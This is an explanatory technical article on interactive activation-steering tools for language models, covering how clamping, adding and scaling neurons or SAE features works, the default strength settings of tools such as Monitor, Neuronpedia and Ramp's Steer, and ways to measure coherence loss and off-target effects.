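# Clamping neurons in interactive steering tools: coherence loss and off-target effects

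## What clamping a neuron does to a language model

An interactive steering tool lets a person change some of a language model's internal activity while the model runs and read the altered answer a moment later. The tool doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the model returns to normal once the user switches the change off. Researchers use such tools to find out what a part of a model does. The tools can also shift a model's topics, tone or habits without retraining it.

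A user might type a concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", choose from a list of internal units whose labels match, press a button to strengthen the chosen unit, and ask the model a question. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held the bridge unit in Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times the highest value it had reached on a large body of ordinary text. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They found that holding a unit at around a hundred times its maximum typically makes the model produce nonsense, such as the same word fragment repeated endlessly.

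### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a clamp left on is applied again for each new token.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated a short written description of each one in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*.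 Their organisation, Transluce, built its steering interface, Monitor, on those descriptions.

For each token, a neuron has one number, its activation. Llama computes it as

activation = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

where z is the token's vector on its way into the MLP, g and u are two weight vectors that belong to the neuron, and SiLU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can have either sign, and so can the activation. Zero is therefore a value in the middle of the range, with meaningful values possible on both sides. Choi and colleagues show one neuron with its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

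The activation affects the rest of the model only through the neuron's write direction, a fixed vector that forms one column of the MLP's last weight matrix. The neuron's output is this vector multiplied by the activation. The layer adds the outputs of all its neurons to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The last layer's version of this vector determines the next-token probabilities, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) notes. The width of the stream and the number of neurons vary a good deal between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that Jones (2026) examined in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, the stream holds 896 numbers per token and each layer has 4,864 neurons writing into it.

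### Clamping, adding and scaling

Call the activation that the input produced a, the neuron's write direction v, and the residual stream after the layer has added its output r. A tool can then do any of these:

- Clamp: a becomes c, and the stream becomes r + (c − a)v.
- Add: a becomes a + t, and the stream becomes r + tv.
- Scale: a becomes m times a, and the stream becomes r + (m − 1)av.

Zeroing a neuron, also called ablation, is a clamp with c = 0.

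Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4 at one token and the user clamps it to 2.0. The difference is 1.6, so the stream for that token gains 1.6v. If the first three entries of v were 0.5, 0 and −0.25, the first three entries of the stream would change by 0.8, 0 and −0.4. Nothing else in that layer's MLP changes. The next layer receives the altered vector, so its neurons take on different activations and its attention carries some of the difference to later tokens. By the last layer, the odds of the next token have shifted.

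At that token, adding 1.6 or scaling by 5 would have done exactly the same thing. At other tokens the operations part company:

| Activation before | Clamp to 2.0 | Add 1.6 | Scale by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.6v | +1.6v | +1.6v |
| 0.1 | +1.9v | +1.6v | +0.4v |
| −0.2 | +2.2v | +1.6v | −0.8v |

Scaling amplifies the neuron's activation, whether positive or negative, and has no effect where the activation is zero. Adding shifts the activation by the same amount at every token, so the variation between tokens remains. Clamping removes that variation, so the neuron contributes 2.0v at every token regardless of the text. A token where the activation was 3.0 would lose 1.0v, so the same clamp can raise the neuron's contribution at some tokens and lower it at others.

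*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a study of steering with single neurons, treats setting an activation and adding to it as the same operation because both move the stream along the same line. The direction is the same, but the length of the move still differs from token to token, as the table shows, which matters when comparing two tools. Liu also notes an exception for the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. In these models, a single neuron can move the stream only so far, however high the user clamps it, and the formulas above no longer hold as written.

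Jones's figures for one neuron in the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B can be used to estimate how big a change 1.6v is. The neuron's write direction has length 0.606, and a typical residual-stream vector at that layer has length 189, so 1.6v would be about 0.5% of the stream's length. Jones's largest push along this neuron raised its activation by 37.4, which is about 140 times its average of 0.27 on a small set of philosophical sentences, but amounts to 12% of the stream's length.

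This proportion matters because each later layer normalises the stream before using it, which discards the vector's length and keeps its direction. The effect of a clamp therefore depends on how far it turns the stream toward v. Clamping one neuron to 20 can have little effect on the text, while clamping another with a longer write direction to the same value can ruin it. The section on clamp strength covers how far the stream can turn before the text collapses.

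### SAE features and steering vectors

Many tools let the user push something other than a neuron. The unit for the Golden Gate Bridge was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It rewrites a residual-stream vector x as a sum:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's activation, and e is the error, which is what the sum does not capture. Training penalises active features, so most features have zero activation on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept.

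To clamp a feature from f to c, they replaced f with c in the sum and left the error term alone. Every other term stays the same, so x becomes x + (c − f)d, which is the neuron formula with d in place of v. Keeping the error term matters because their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Without it, the model would have run on an approximation that could miss up to 35% of that variance. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes the clamp alongside a simpler rule that adds the feature's direction, so that x becomes x + td. It also tests a one-sided clamp, which raises a feature only where it falls short of the target.

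Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE features correspond to individual neurons by correlating the activations of a random subset of features with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A researcher can build a steering vector without a dictionary of features by writing two contrasting sets of prompts, recording the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracting one average from the other. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives an example in which the sets are safe and malicious requests about code, and the difference between their averages is a vector for "code safety". Jones built a steering vector from just sixteen short texts, eight philosophical sentences and eight plain ones such as "The package weighs two kilograms." The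 tool replaces the residual stream h with h + αs, where s is the steering vector and α is the strength. An ordinary steering vector has no current value for the tool to overwrite, so the tool adds the same αs at every token it steers.

These controls use different units. In the neuron example above, 2.0 is a raw activation. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, a setting of 10 means ten times a feature's observed maximum. Jones rescaled his vector so that α = 0.07 adds 7% of a typical residual-stream vector.

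### Why one neuron carries several concepts

A neuron is polysemantic when it responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes this to limits on what a model can represent and to superposition, the packing of more concepts into a vector space than the space has dimensions. The concepts' directions must then overlap, and one neuron contributes to many of them. Write directions overlap for a similar reason. A layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 of them, and at most 896 could be at right angles to one another.

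Limited capacity may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also points to tokenisation, which splits words into pieces whose meaning depends on context, and to the random initial weights, which can leave a neuron close to several concepts even in a model with spare capacity. The same paper compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active on positive film reviews from the IMDB dataset with the 30% most active on negative ones, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60%. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because unrelated groups of that size would already overlap by about 30%, and both sets of reviews are English prose about films.

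Templeton and colleagues inspected fifty random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Users of Transluce's interface found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

A neuron's label can also mislead users. One neuron in Llama's last layer responds to the letters "ab" in words such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Choi and colleagues' system proposed several descriptions of it and scored each by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, with 1 as a perfect match. The description that listed such fragments scored 0.86, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. If the tool had kept the second description, a user who wanted more reliable answers would have been steering with a neuron that responds to "ab". The system discards poor descriptions like this one, but it writes its descriptions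 from the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, so they largely omit what the neuron does at weaker activations.

This makes side effects likely because v is a single fixed vector. A user who raises a neuron for one of its concepts adds all of v, including any part that affects later layers as the neuron's other concepts would. When the model runs normally, many other neurons are active at the same time, and the combination presumably determines which concept applies. A clamp raises one neuron without raising the others. Templeton and colleagues similarly suspect that they needed settings beyond a feature's natural range because they were moving one feature that would normally be active together with several related ones. A higher setting makes up for the missing activity, but it enlarges the unwanted parts of v in the same proportion.

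*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested a narrow version of this with words that have two senses, such as "match" and "light". It replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their averages. When the neurons did not distinguish the two senses of "match", the edit damaged both senses equally. Choosing neurons that did distinguish the senses made the edit 5.5 times as targeted for "match" and 12 times as targeted for "light". The effects were small in absolute terms, as expected from changing about fifty neurons out of thousands. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) found that intervening on more polysemantic neurons tends to change a model's output more, though a larger change is not necessarily unwanted.

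SAE features and steering vectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. *VIAS* notes that steering vectors for two values can point in nearly the same direction. Steering toward one value then also steers toward the other.

### Coherence loss and off-target effects

Suppose that a user strengthens some neurons labelled "ocean" and asks the model how long to boil an egg. The user hopes for a correct answer with a little sea in it. Here are two ways for it to go wrong, both invented for illustration:

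- Coherence loss (invented): "Boil the egg the waves the waves the waves the waves the"
- Off-target effect (invented): "Like the tide, an egg rewards patience: boil it for forty minutes."

Coherence is how fluent, non-repetitive and logically connected the output remains. It can decline gradually, and the extreme case is collapse, where the text turns into repetition or scrambled words. In Liu's geometric account, collapse happens when the added vector dominates the stream. The stream then points along v regardless of the input, leaving the model little information to distinguish one context from another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach a compatible result for steering vectors in a simplified mathematical model, where increasing the strength concentrates probability on a few tokens.

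An off-target effect is a change in behaviour that the user did not ask for. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues use "off-target" more narrowly, for tokens outside the concept being steered toward.) The second line has the sea imagery the user wanted and its grammar is sound, but the cooking time is wrong. The unrequested change could as easily have been a refusal, a switch of language or a more flattering tone. A repetition count or a quick read would not reveal the problem, and the user would find it only by testing the model on something unrelated to the sea.

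## The settings that steering tools offer by default

A steering tool's default settings determine whether it clamps activations, adds to them or scales them, how many neurons or features one request covers, what a strength of 1 means, and which tokens the change affects. Many users will probably keep these defaults. They differ so much between tools that a strength of 0.5 makes a sizeable change in one and almost none in another.

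### Monitor: a fraction of each neuron's extreme value

Transluce released Monitor, a tool for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in October 2024. When the user types a phrase, the tool searches the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated and picks the k neurons whose descriptions match best. The user then deactivates or strengthens the whole set. By default, k is 500 for deactivating (about 0.11% of the model's 458,752 neurons) and 50 for strengthening (about 0.011%).

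Because k fixes the number of neurons selected regardless of how well they match, a narrow query can select neurons that have little to do with it. If only thirty descriptions fit the phrase well, the tool fills the other 470 places with weaker matches and zeroes those neurons too.

The strength is a multiplier. Each neuron has a reference value q, an extreme quantile of its own activations, and Monitor clamps the neuron to

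c = s × q

where s is the strength. The default for deactivating is s = 0, which is ordinary zeroing, and the default for strengthening is s = 0.5. Take an invented neuron with q = 3.0. Strength 0.5 clamps it to 1.5, so a token where the input had produced 0.1 gains 1.4v, where v is the neuron's write direction. A token where the input had produced 2.4 loses 0.9v. The strengthening default thus turns a neuron down at the few tokens where it was already most active.

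Scaling by q has a clear advantage over setting a raw activation because neurons differ in how strongly they normally activate. A single raw value for fifty neurons would be modest for some and far out of range for others. Scaling each neuron by its own q sets one that peaks at 0.2 to 0.1 and one that peaks at 8 to 4.

Transluce's write-up of Monitor is unclear about which quantile q is. It gives the 10⁻⁵ quantile as the unit for steering but the 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile as the unit for displaying activations. These are at opposite ends of the neuron's range, since only one activation in 100,000 falls below the first and only one in 100,000 rises above the second. If the two values were −2.0 and 3.0, strength 0.5 would mean −1.0 on one reading and 1.5 on the other. For the neuron that is negative on the Pacific Northwest and positive on "east coast", the literal reading would steer the model toward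 the Pacific Northwest when the user had searched for the east coast. More likely, q is the quantile at whichever end matches the description, since Monitor has a rule for a neuron's two signs (see the section on suppressing and amplifying). Readers who need the exact value can take it from the code. The deactivating default is the same either way, because zero times either quantile is zero.

By default, the clamp covers every token of the initial system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and of the user's first message. It doesn't cover the model's reply, so it affects the reply only through attention to the altered prompt tokens. The section on set size and tokens describes what changes when the clamp covers other tokens.

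Transluce (2024) published the code for Monitor and for the neuron descriptions in a public repository dated 31 October 2024, under a licence that allows free reuse. Running a local copy requires access keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, a token for downloading Llama-3.1, and some further settings for Monitor. In April 2026 Transluce still featured the repository on its GitHub page. The page has no information about the hosted version, so users may need to install the tool themselves.

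### Neuronpedia: a vector times two numbers

Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing and steering SAE features. According to its current documentation, *Steering*, users can search for features by their explanations, enter a feature's index, or upload a vector. Each selection gets its own slider, so users steer with one feature or vector until they add another. The documentation doesn't give the slider's starting value or range.

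The default method, Simple Additive, adds the strength times the vector to the model's activations. A second setting, the Strength Multiple, multiplies the strengths of all the features at once. The documentation's example of a request from a program has both. It steers the small model Gemma 2 2B with feature 3124 at layer 20, on the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is", with strength 38.5 and a multiple of 4. The tool therefore adds

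38.5 × 4 × v = 154v

and somebody who copied only the 38.5 would get a quarter of the push. If v has length 1, the added vector has length 154, which would be 81% of the length of the stream that Jones measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Gemma's stream has a different length, so the comparison only shows why the figure of 154 can't be judged without knowing the model.

A second example on the same page uploads a "dinosaurs" vector for the same layer of the chat version of the model and gives it a default strength of 44. This may not be much gentler than 154, because the effect also depends on the size of the numbers in the vector. Doubling every number and halving the strength gives exactly the same result.

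Two alternatives to the default treat the strength quite differently. Both start from the part of the activations that lies along the vector. Orthogonal Decomp multiplies that part by the strength and keeps everything else. Projection Cap doesn't let that part go past the strength. Take a vector of length 1, a strength of 3, and a token whose component along the vector is 2:

- Simple Additive gives 2 + 3 = 5.
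- Orthogonal Decomp gives 2 × 3 = 6.
- Projection Cap, taken as a ceiling, leaves it at 2.

At a strength of 3, a token with a component of 5 ends up with 8 under the additive method, 15 under Orthogonal Decomp and 3 under Projection Cap. A component of −1 becomes 2, −3 and −1 respectively. A strength of 0 has no effect in the additive method but deletes the component in Orthogonal Decomp, where a strength of 1 changes nothing. A user who switches from the additive method to Orthogonal Decomp and leaves the slider at 38.5 therefore multiplies the component by 38.5. Projection Cap leaves tokens already within the limit unchanged. Neuronpedia uses it in the Assistant Axis, a demonstration from January 2026 that shows an ordinary Llama 70B beside a capped one.

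With a negative strength, the additive method subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the feature was inactive. The documentation describes this as removing the feature, which isn't quite right because there was nothing to remove at those tokens.

A user who wants to push a neuron on Neuronpedia could upload its write direction as a custom vector. This amounts to the "add" operation from the previous section, except that in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 it bypasses the rescaling that limits a single neuron, because the tool adds custom vectors directly to the residual stream. Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026, but its steering documentation still mentions only features and vectors.

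Several of the remaining settings affect how visible the damage is. The Presence Penalty makes tokens that the model has already written less likely, and setting it to 0 turns it off. It affects the choice of the next token, not the activations, so it can hide repetition without fixing its cause. When testing how far a feature can be pushed, it is better to leave the penalty at 0, as the documentation's example does. Temperature sets how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures a fixed seed makes a run repeatable. Steer Special Tokens also applies the steering to the markers that open the text or a speaker's turn.

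For every message, the site shows the default model's reply on the left and the steered model's on the right. This is the interface's most useful protection against off-target effects, because a wrong boiling time for an egg is easy to notice next to the correct one. But it only works for questions that users think to ask. A program can test more questions, since each request returns both outputs and the limit of 240 requests an hour is enough to run thirty prompts at eight strengths each.

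### Limits and presets in place of a free number

*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a chat interface from September 2024 that clamped SAE features in the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As in Templeton and colleagues' experiments, the tool left the SAE's error term unchanged. It scaled every intervention to lie between −h_max and h_max, where h_max is the feature's highest activation in the dataset Goodfire used for labelling. A feature's natural activation can't be negative, so a negative setting does more than switch the feature off. It pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to the feature's.

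Goodfire's range ended at a tenth of the setting that produced the Golden Gate Bridge answers, with both measured in multiples of the maximum activation. A limit like this presumably spares users a good deal of nonsense but also keeps them from seeing effects that appear only at stronger settings.

Goodfire's interface also chose candidates differently from Monitor's, by their influence on the model's reply rather than by matching a query to labels. For a token in the reply, it calculated how much a small change in each feature would raise that token's score relative to the average score of all tokens. It summed the results over all positions in the text and listed the features with the highest totals. Users still relied on labels to choose from the list. Some listed features responded reliably to steering, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Goodfire suspects this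 is because the SAE at layer 19 captures only part of a concept when the model spreads it over several layers.

By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both the interface and the API that let other programs steer its models. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which introduced features for a much larger model through that API, carries the same deprecation notice. Goodfire's Auto Steer is discussed in the section on steering vectors and prompts.

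Clarity, a tool from the company Guide Labs, has no numeric strength setting. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, describe it as an invitation-only research preview built on the company's Steerling-8B, a model whose concepts were built in during training, so the tool needs no SAE. A steering button opens a search box for concepts. In their example, a user who has asked about African fauna searches for "marine" and adds the concept "Marine Sea Life". Clarity preselects Amplify, but the user can choose Suppress instead. A Compare panel shows the result beside the answer to the original prompt, and another panel lists the concepts behind each chunk of text. Plant and Guo give no strength value or unit. The interface is simple to use, but a user who finds the effect too strong has no obvious way to reduce it.

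Steer comes from the research group of Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software. In Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, the user names any concept and the system builds a steering vector for it from about 70 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair share a structure and differ in topic, for instance tracking receipts and tracking workouts. The tool then adds c times the vector at five of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B-IT (layers 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47), and the user picks c from three presets:

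| Model | Low | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B-IT | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Ramp Labs describes the default as the setting where the concept is clear and the model's reasoning is intact, with subtler presets below it and a riskier one above. This description fits the medium preset. The company started with Qwen and moved to Gemma partly because Qwen, when steered strongly, switched to Chinese in the middle of an English answer about pizza.

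### The defaults side by side

The table lists the default settings that the tools' makers have published. "Set size" is the number of neurons, features or concepts that a tool steers at once by default.

| Tool | What the user pushes | Operation | Unit of strength | Default strength | Default set size | Tokens | Warnings about damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Neurons | Clamp | Extreme quantile of each neuron's activation | 0 to deactivate, 0.5 to strengthen | 500 to deactivate, 50 to strengthen | Initial system and user prompt | None in the code's README |
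| Neuronpedia | SAE features, custom vectors | Addition, with two alternatives | Multiples of the vector | Not documented (example: 38.5 × 4) | One per slider | Special tokens optional, otherwise not specified | None in the steering documentation |
| Goodfire's interface (deprecated) | SAE features | Clamp | Highest observed value of the feature | Not published | User's pick from a ranked list | Every position, by implication | None described |
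| Clarity | Concepts built into the model | Not published | None shown | "Amplify", without a number | One per search | Not published | None described |
| Steer | One steering vector at five layers | Addition | Multiples of the vector | 0.75 on Gemma 3 (medium) | One concept | Not specified | None described in the tool |

None of the makers describes an on-screen message that tells a user when a setting has gone past what the maker tested (last column). Ramp Labs does caution in its write-up that at the strong preset, output quality starts to drop as the model focuses excessively on the concept.

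### Why a strength cannot be carried from one tool to another

A setting of 0.5 means something different in each tool. In Monitor, it holds a neuron at half of an extreme value. In Goodfire's interface, it would have been half of a feature's highest observed activation. Under Neuronpedia's additive method, it adds half a vector, while the documented setting of 154 is about three hundred times as large. Under Orthogonal Decomp, it weakens the concept by half. In Steer, it is just below the low preset on Gemma and close to the strong preset on Qwen.

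Converting the units would not make an addition equivalent to a clamp, because a clamp changes the stream by a different amount at each token and an addition doesn't. A user could upload the invented Monitor neuron's write direction to Neuronpedia and choose a strength of 1.4 with a multiple of 1. The resulting addition would match the clamp at the first token in the example but push in the opposite direction from the clamp at the second.

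The effect of a given strength also depends on how many layers or neurons a tool steers. Ramp Labs found Gemma considerably more sensitive than Qwen, and Gemma was nearly unusable at Qwen's settings. Yet the Gemma presets are about twice as high as the Qwen ones. One plausible reason is that Steer intervenes at five layers in Gemma, whereas Ramp Labs lists sixteen steering layers for Qwen (10 to 25). Each layer's addition stays in the stream for the next, so a small c at sixteen layers can add up to more than a larger c at five. Set size matters similarly in Monitor, where a strength of 0.5 on 50 neurons isn't the same intervention as 0.5 on 500.

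Even within one tool and one model, a strength doesn't carry over from one concept to another. Ramp Labs first tuned three settings on the concept "Ramp" and reused them for everything else. A strength that slightly shifted the model toward expense management could ruin its answers when the concept was seventeenth-century Dutch painting. Part of the cause was that abstract concepts such as absurdism tended to give shorter vectors than concrete ones such as marine biology, and c multiplies the vector's length. Dividing each vector by its length would remove that part of the problem. Ramp Labs instead chose fixed presets for each model, which limit how badly a user can overshoot but don't correct for the difference between concepts.

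The least bad common unit for comparing two tools is the length of the change as a share of the residual stream's length, as in the previous section's estimate for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A user with access to the activations can compute it for any of these operations. Two changes with the same share can still have different effects because they point in different directions, but the share at least shows when one change is fifty times as large as another.

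### Which defaults have evidence behind them

Steer is the only one of the five tools whose makers have published a test behind their default. Ramp Labs tried eight sets of layers, five values of c from 0.05 to 0.75, four concepts and eight prompts on Gemma 3, for a total of 1,280 outputs. A language model graded each output for coherence and overall quality, and Ramp Labs also measured how densely the concept's keywords appeared. It counted unusable outputs as degenerate: repetition loops, gibberish, or complete failures to stay on topic.

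| Layers steered | c | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five spaced-out layers (the default) | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 layers in mid-network | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 layers, middle to late | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 layers, middle to late | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 candidate layers | 0.35 | 73% |

The default set of layers clearly did best here, with its coherence score falling from 0.878 at c = 0.05 to 0.858 at c = 0.75. The reason is less certain. Ramp Labs credits the kind of layer. In the five default layers, each token can attend to the whole text, while most of Gemma's layers are local, meaning each token can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. But the default also steers at only five layers, while the other sets steer at twelve or more, and steering at fewer layers would disturb the model less whatever their kind. A fairer test would have compared five layers of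 one kind with five of the other at similar depths. Ramp Labs does report that local layers did worse at the same depth, but gives no figures.

Ramp Labs acknowledges that the sweep is small. Four concepts and eight prompts give 32 outputs for each setting, but the published rates of 57%, 73% and 83% fit 30 outputs and not 32, so some outputs may be missing. A setting with no failures in about 30 outputs could still have a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. The write-up's results table also lists Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although the sweep it accompanies was on Gemma 3 27B, so the table's figures can't support the Gemma 3 presets.

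The medium preset, 0.75, is the highest value in the sweep. The strong preset, 1, is above that range, so the published zero rate doesn't cover it. Ramp Labs calibrated the presets through further testing on a range of concepts but gives no numbers from those tests. The sweep also doesn't measure off-target effects. The claim that the default leaves the model's reasoning intact is based on grades for coherence and quality, and a fluent answer with a wrong fact could score well on both.

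The evidence for Clarity consists of demonstrations. In one, Plant and Guo ask the chatbot to describe a computer scientist, and it describes a man. When they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the answer becomes gender-neutral. They conclude that one can be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring. One neutral paragraph is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show how the model would rank two applicants. Suppressing a concept with that name may well also affect every "manager" and "engineer" in the text, which matters for hiring.

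Goodfire says it achieved meaningful changes in output with little loss of performance, but its account includes no measurement of that loss. Neuronpedia's documentation explains how to use the settings but does not evaluate them, which is reasonable because users choose the model, feature and strength themselves.

Monitor's write-up reports no tests of fluency or general capability. Its experiment on comparing numbers, described in the section on set size, tests whether deactivation helps on one kind of question. The write-up therefore doesn't show how often the default of 50 neurons at half strength garbles an ordinary answer, or what else deactivating 500 neurons impairs. Goodfire's findings give some indirect support for using a larger set when deactivating. Strengthening one feature usually worked, whereas blocking a behaviour often required pushing several features negative. Goodfire's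 guess is that the model can restore what a single blocked feature supplied. This is a reason to expect deactivation to need more neurons than strengthening, but it doesn't show that 500 is the right number.

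## How to measure lost coherence and off-target effects

The tool makers' published tests cover few settings, so users need to test the neurons they choose. Simple counts or a grading model can detect much of the lost coherence. To find off-target effects, users need to compare the steered and unsteered models' answers to unrelated questions.

### A test to run before trusting a setting

1. Write about thirty prompts and keep them fixed. Ten might invite the concept. The other twenty should have nothing to do with it: arithmetic, plain facts, a few lines of code, a request that the model ought to refuse. Set the temperature and any presence penalty to 0.
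2. Run every prompt without steering and save the answers.
3. Run them again at six to eight strengths, from one too weak to notice to one that plainly ruins the text.
4. Repeat the sweep with the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.
5. Read some answers at every strength before looking at any scores.

Models also make mistakes without steering, so the unsteered answers are needed as a baseline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which introduces an evaluation suite called SteerScope, reports each side effect as the unsteered model's average score minus the steered model's on the same prompts. A positive number means that steering lowered the average score.

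It is hard to guess which unrelated tasks steering will affect, so testing a varied set of prompts is safer than testing a few that seem likely to break. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) recorded how steering toward each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering toward one behaviour could change a second even when steering toward the second did not change the first.

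Clamping random neurons shows how much damage any push of that size would do. If clamping fifty "ocean" neurons does as much harm as clamping fifty random ones, the harm has little to do with the ocean concept. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions, with grade-school maths as the nominal target, lowered average accuracy over eleven tasks by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points.

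For a fair comparison, the chosen neurons and the random set should change the residual stream by vectors of the same length. Neurons that share a topic probably write in partly the same direction, so at the same strength their contributions add up to a longer vector than those of unrelated neurons. A user who can't measure the stream can at least try several random sets.

### Repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a bigram is a run of two. The distinct-bigram ratio is

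distinct-2 = number of different bigrams / total number of bigrams

A text that never repeats a token pair scores 1, and the score of a looping text approaches 0 as the text gets longer. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) multiplies this ratio by the corresponding ratios for three-token and four-token sequences to get a single diversity score.

Here are four invented answers to the question of how long to boil an egg, with each word counted as one token:

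| Invented answer | Different bigrams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |
| "Boil the egg the waves the waves the waves the waves the" | 5 of 11 | 0.45 |
| "Like the tide, an egg rewards patience: boil it for forty minutes." | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |
| "Salt egg harbour under nine the boil lantern of wet minutes seven" | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |

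The ratio detects only the loop. The correct answer, the answer with the wrong cooking time, and the scrambled line all get a perfect score, even though the scrambled line is also incoherent.

Longer texts have a lower share of distinct word pairs even when nothing is wrong, because ordinary pairs such as "of the" recur. Comparisons therefore need answers of similar length. Repetition can also build up over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the share of repeated four-token runs within each reply of Llama-3.3-70B. Under one steering method, that share rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, which a test with single questions would have missed.

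### Perplexity and next-token agreement

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually report the steered perplexity divided by the unsteered perplexity, so 1 means no change.

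A common method is to measure the perplexity of the steered answers with a language model, but collapsed text can score well because repetition is easy to predict. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B toward formality. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the perplexity ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.72, an apparent improvement. At 0.6 the model produced strings like "singular and singularly singular", yet the ratio was only 1.15. An independent model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same text a ratio of 1.13, so using a different scorer doesn't solve the problem.

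The alternative is to measure the steered model's perplexity on a fixed piece of ordinary text. Repetitive loops can't lower this perplexity, because the steered model didn't write the text. But this measurement shows only how well the model predicts existing text, not what the model would write when continuing from its own mistakes.

Top-1 agreement can also be measured on a fixed text. It is the share of positions at which the steered and unsteered models have the same most likely next token. Every mismatch counts equally, so replacing "big" with "large" lowers the score as much as replacing "ten" with "forty", and one wrong number in a long answer barely lowers it.

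### A panel of measures: ScopeSAE

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used perplexity, top-1 agreement and two other measures in *ScopeSAE*. The first is the absolute change in entropy at each token, averaged over tokens. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, and it is low when the model is nearly certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The second is the cosine similarity between the last layer's vectors before and after steering, where 1 means that the direction did not change.

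Their model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They chose SAE features that were more active on either the preferred ("helpful") or the rejected ("harmful") replies in a public dataset of paired answers. To amplify a feature they added the strength to its activation, and to suppress it they subtracted the strength. They call the result "clamped", but in the terms of the first section it is an addition. Each cell gives the value at strength 10 and then at strength 20:

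| Feature and direction | Perplexity ratio | Entropy change | Cosine similarity | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, amplified | 1.38 → 2.71 | 0.65 → 1.09 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.60 |
| Helpful, suppressed | 1.39 → 2.17 | 0.67 → 1.15 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.61 |
| Harmful, amplified | 1.34 → 2.25 | 0.58 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.61 |
| Harmful, suppressed | 1.37 → 2.08 | 0.71 → 1.32 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.60 |

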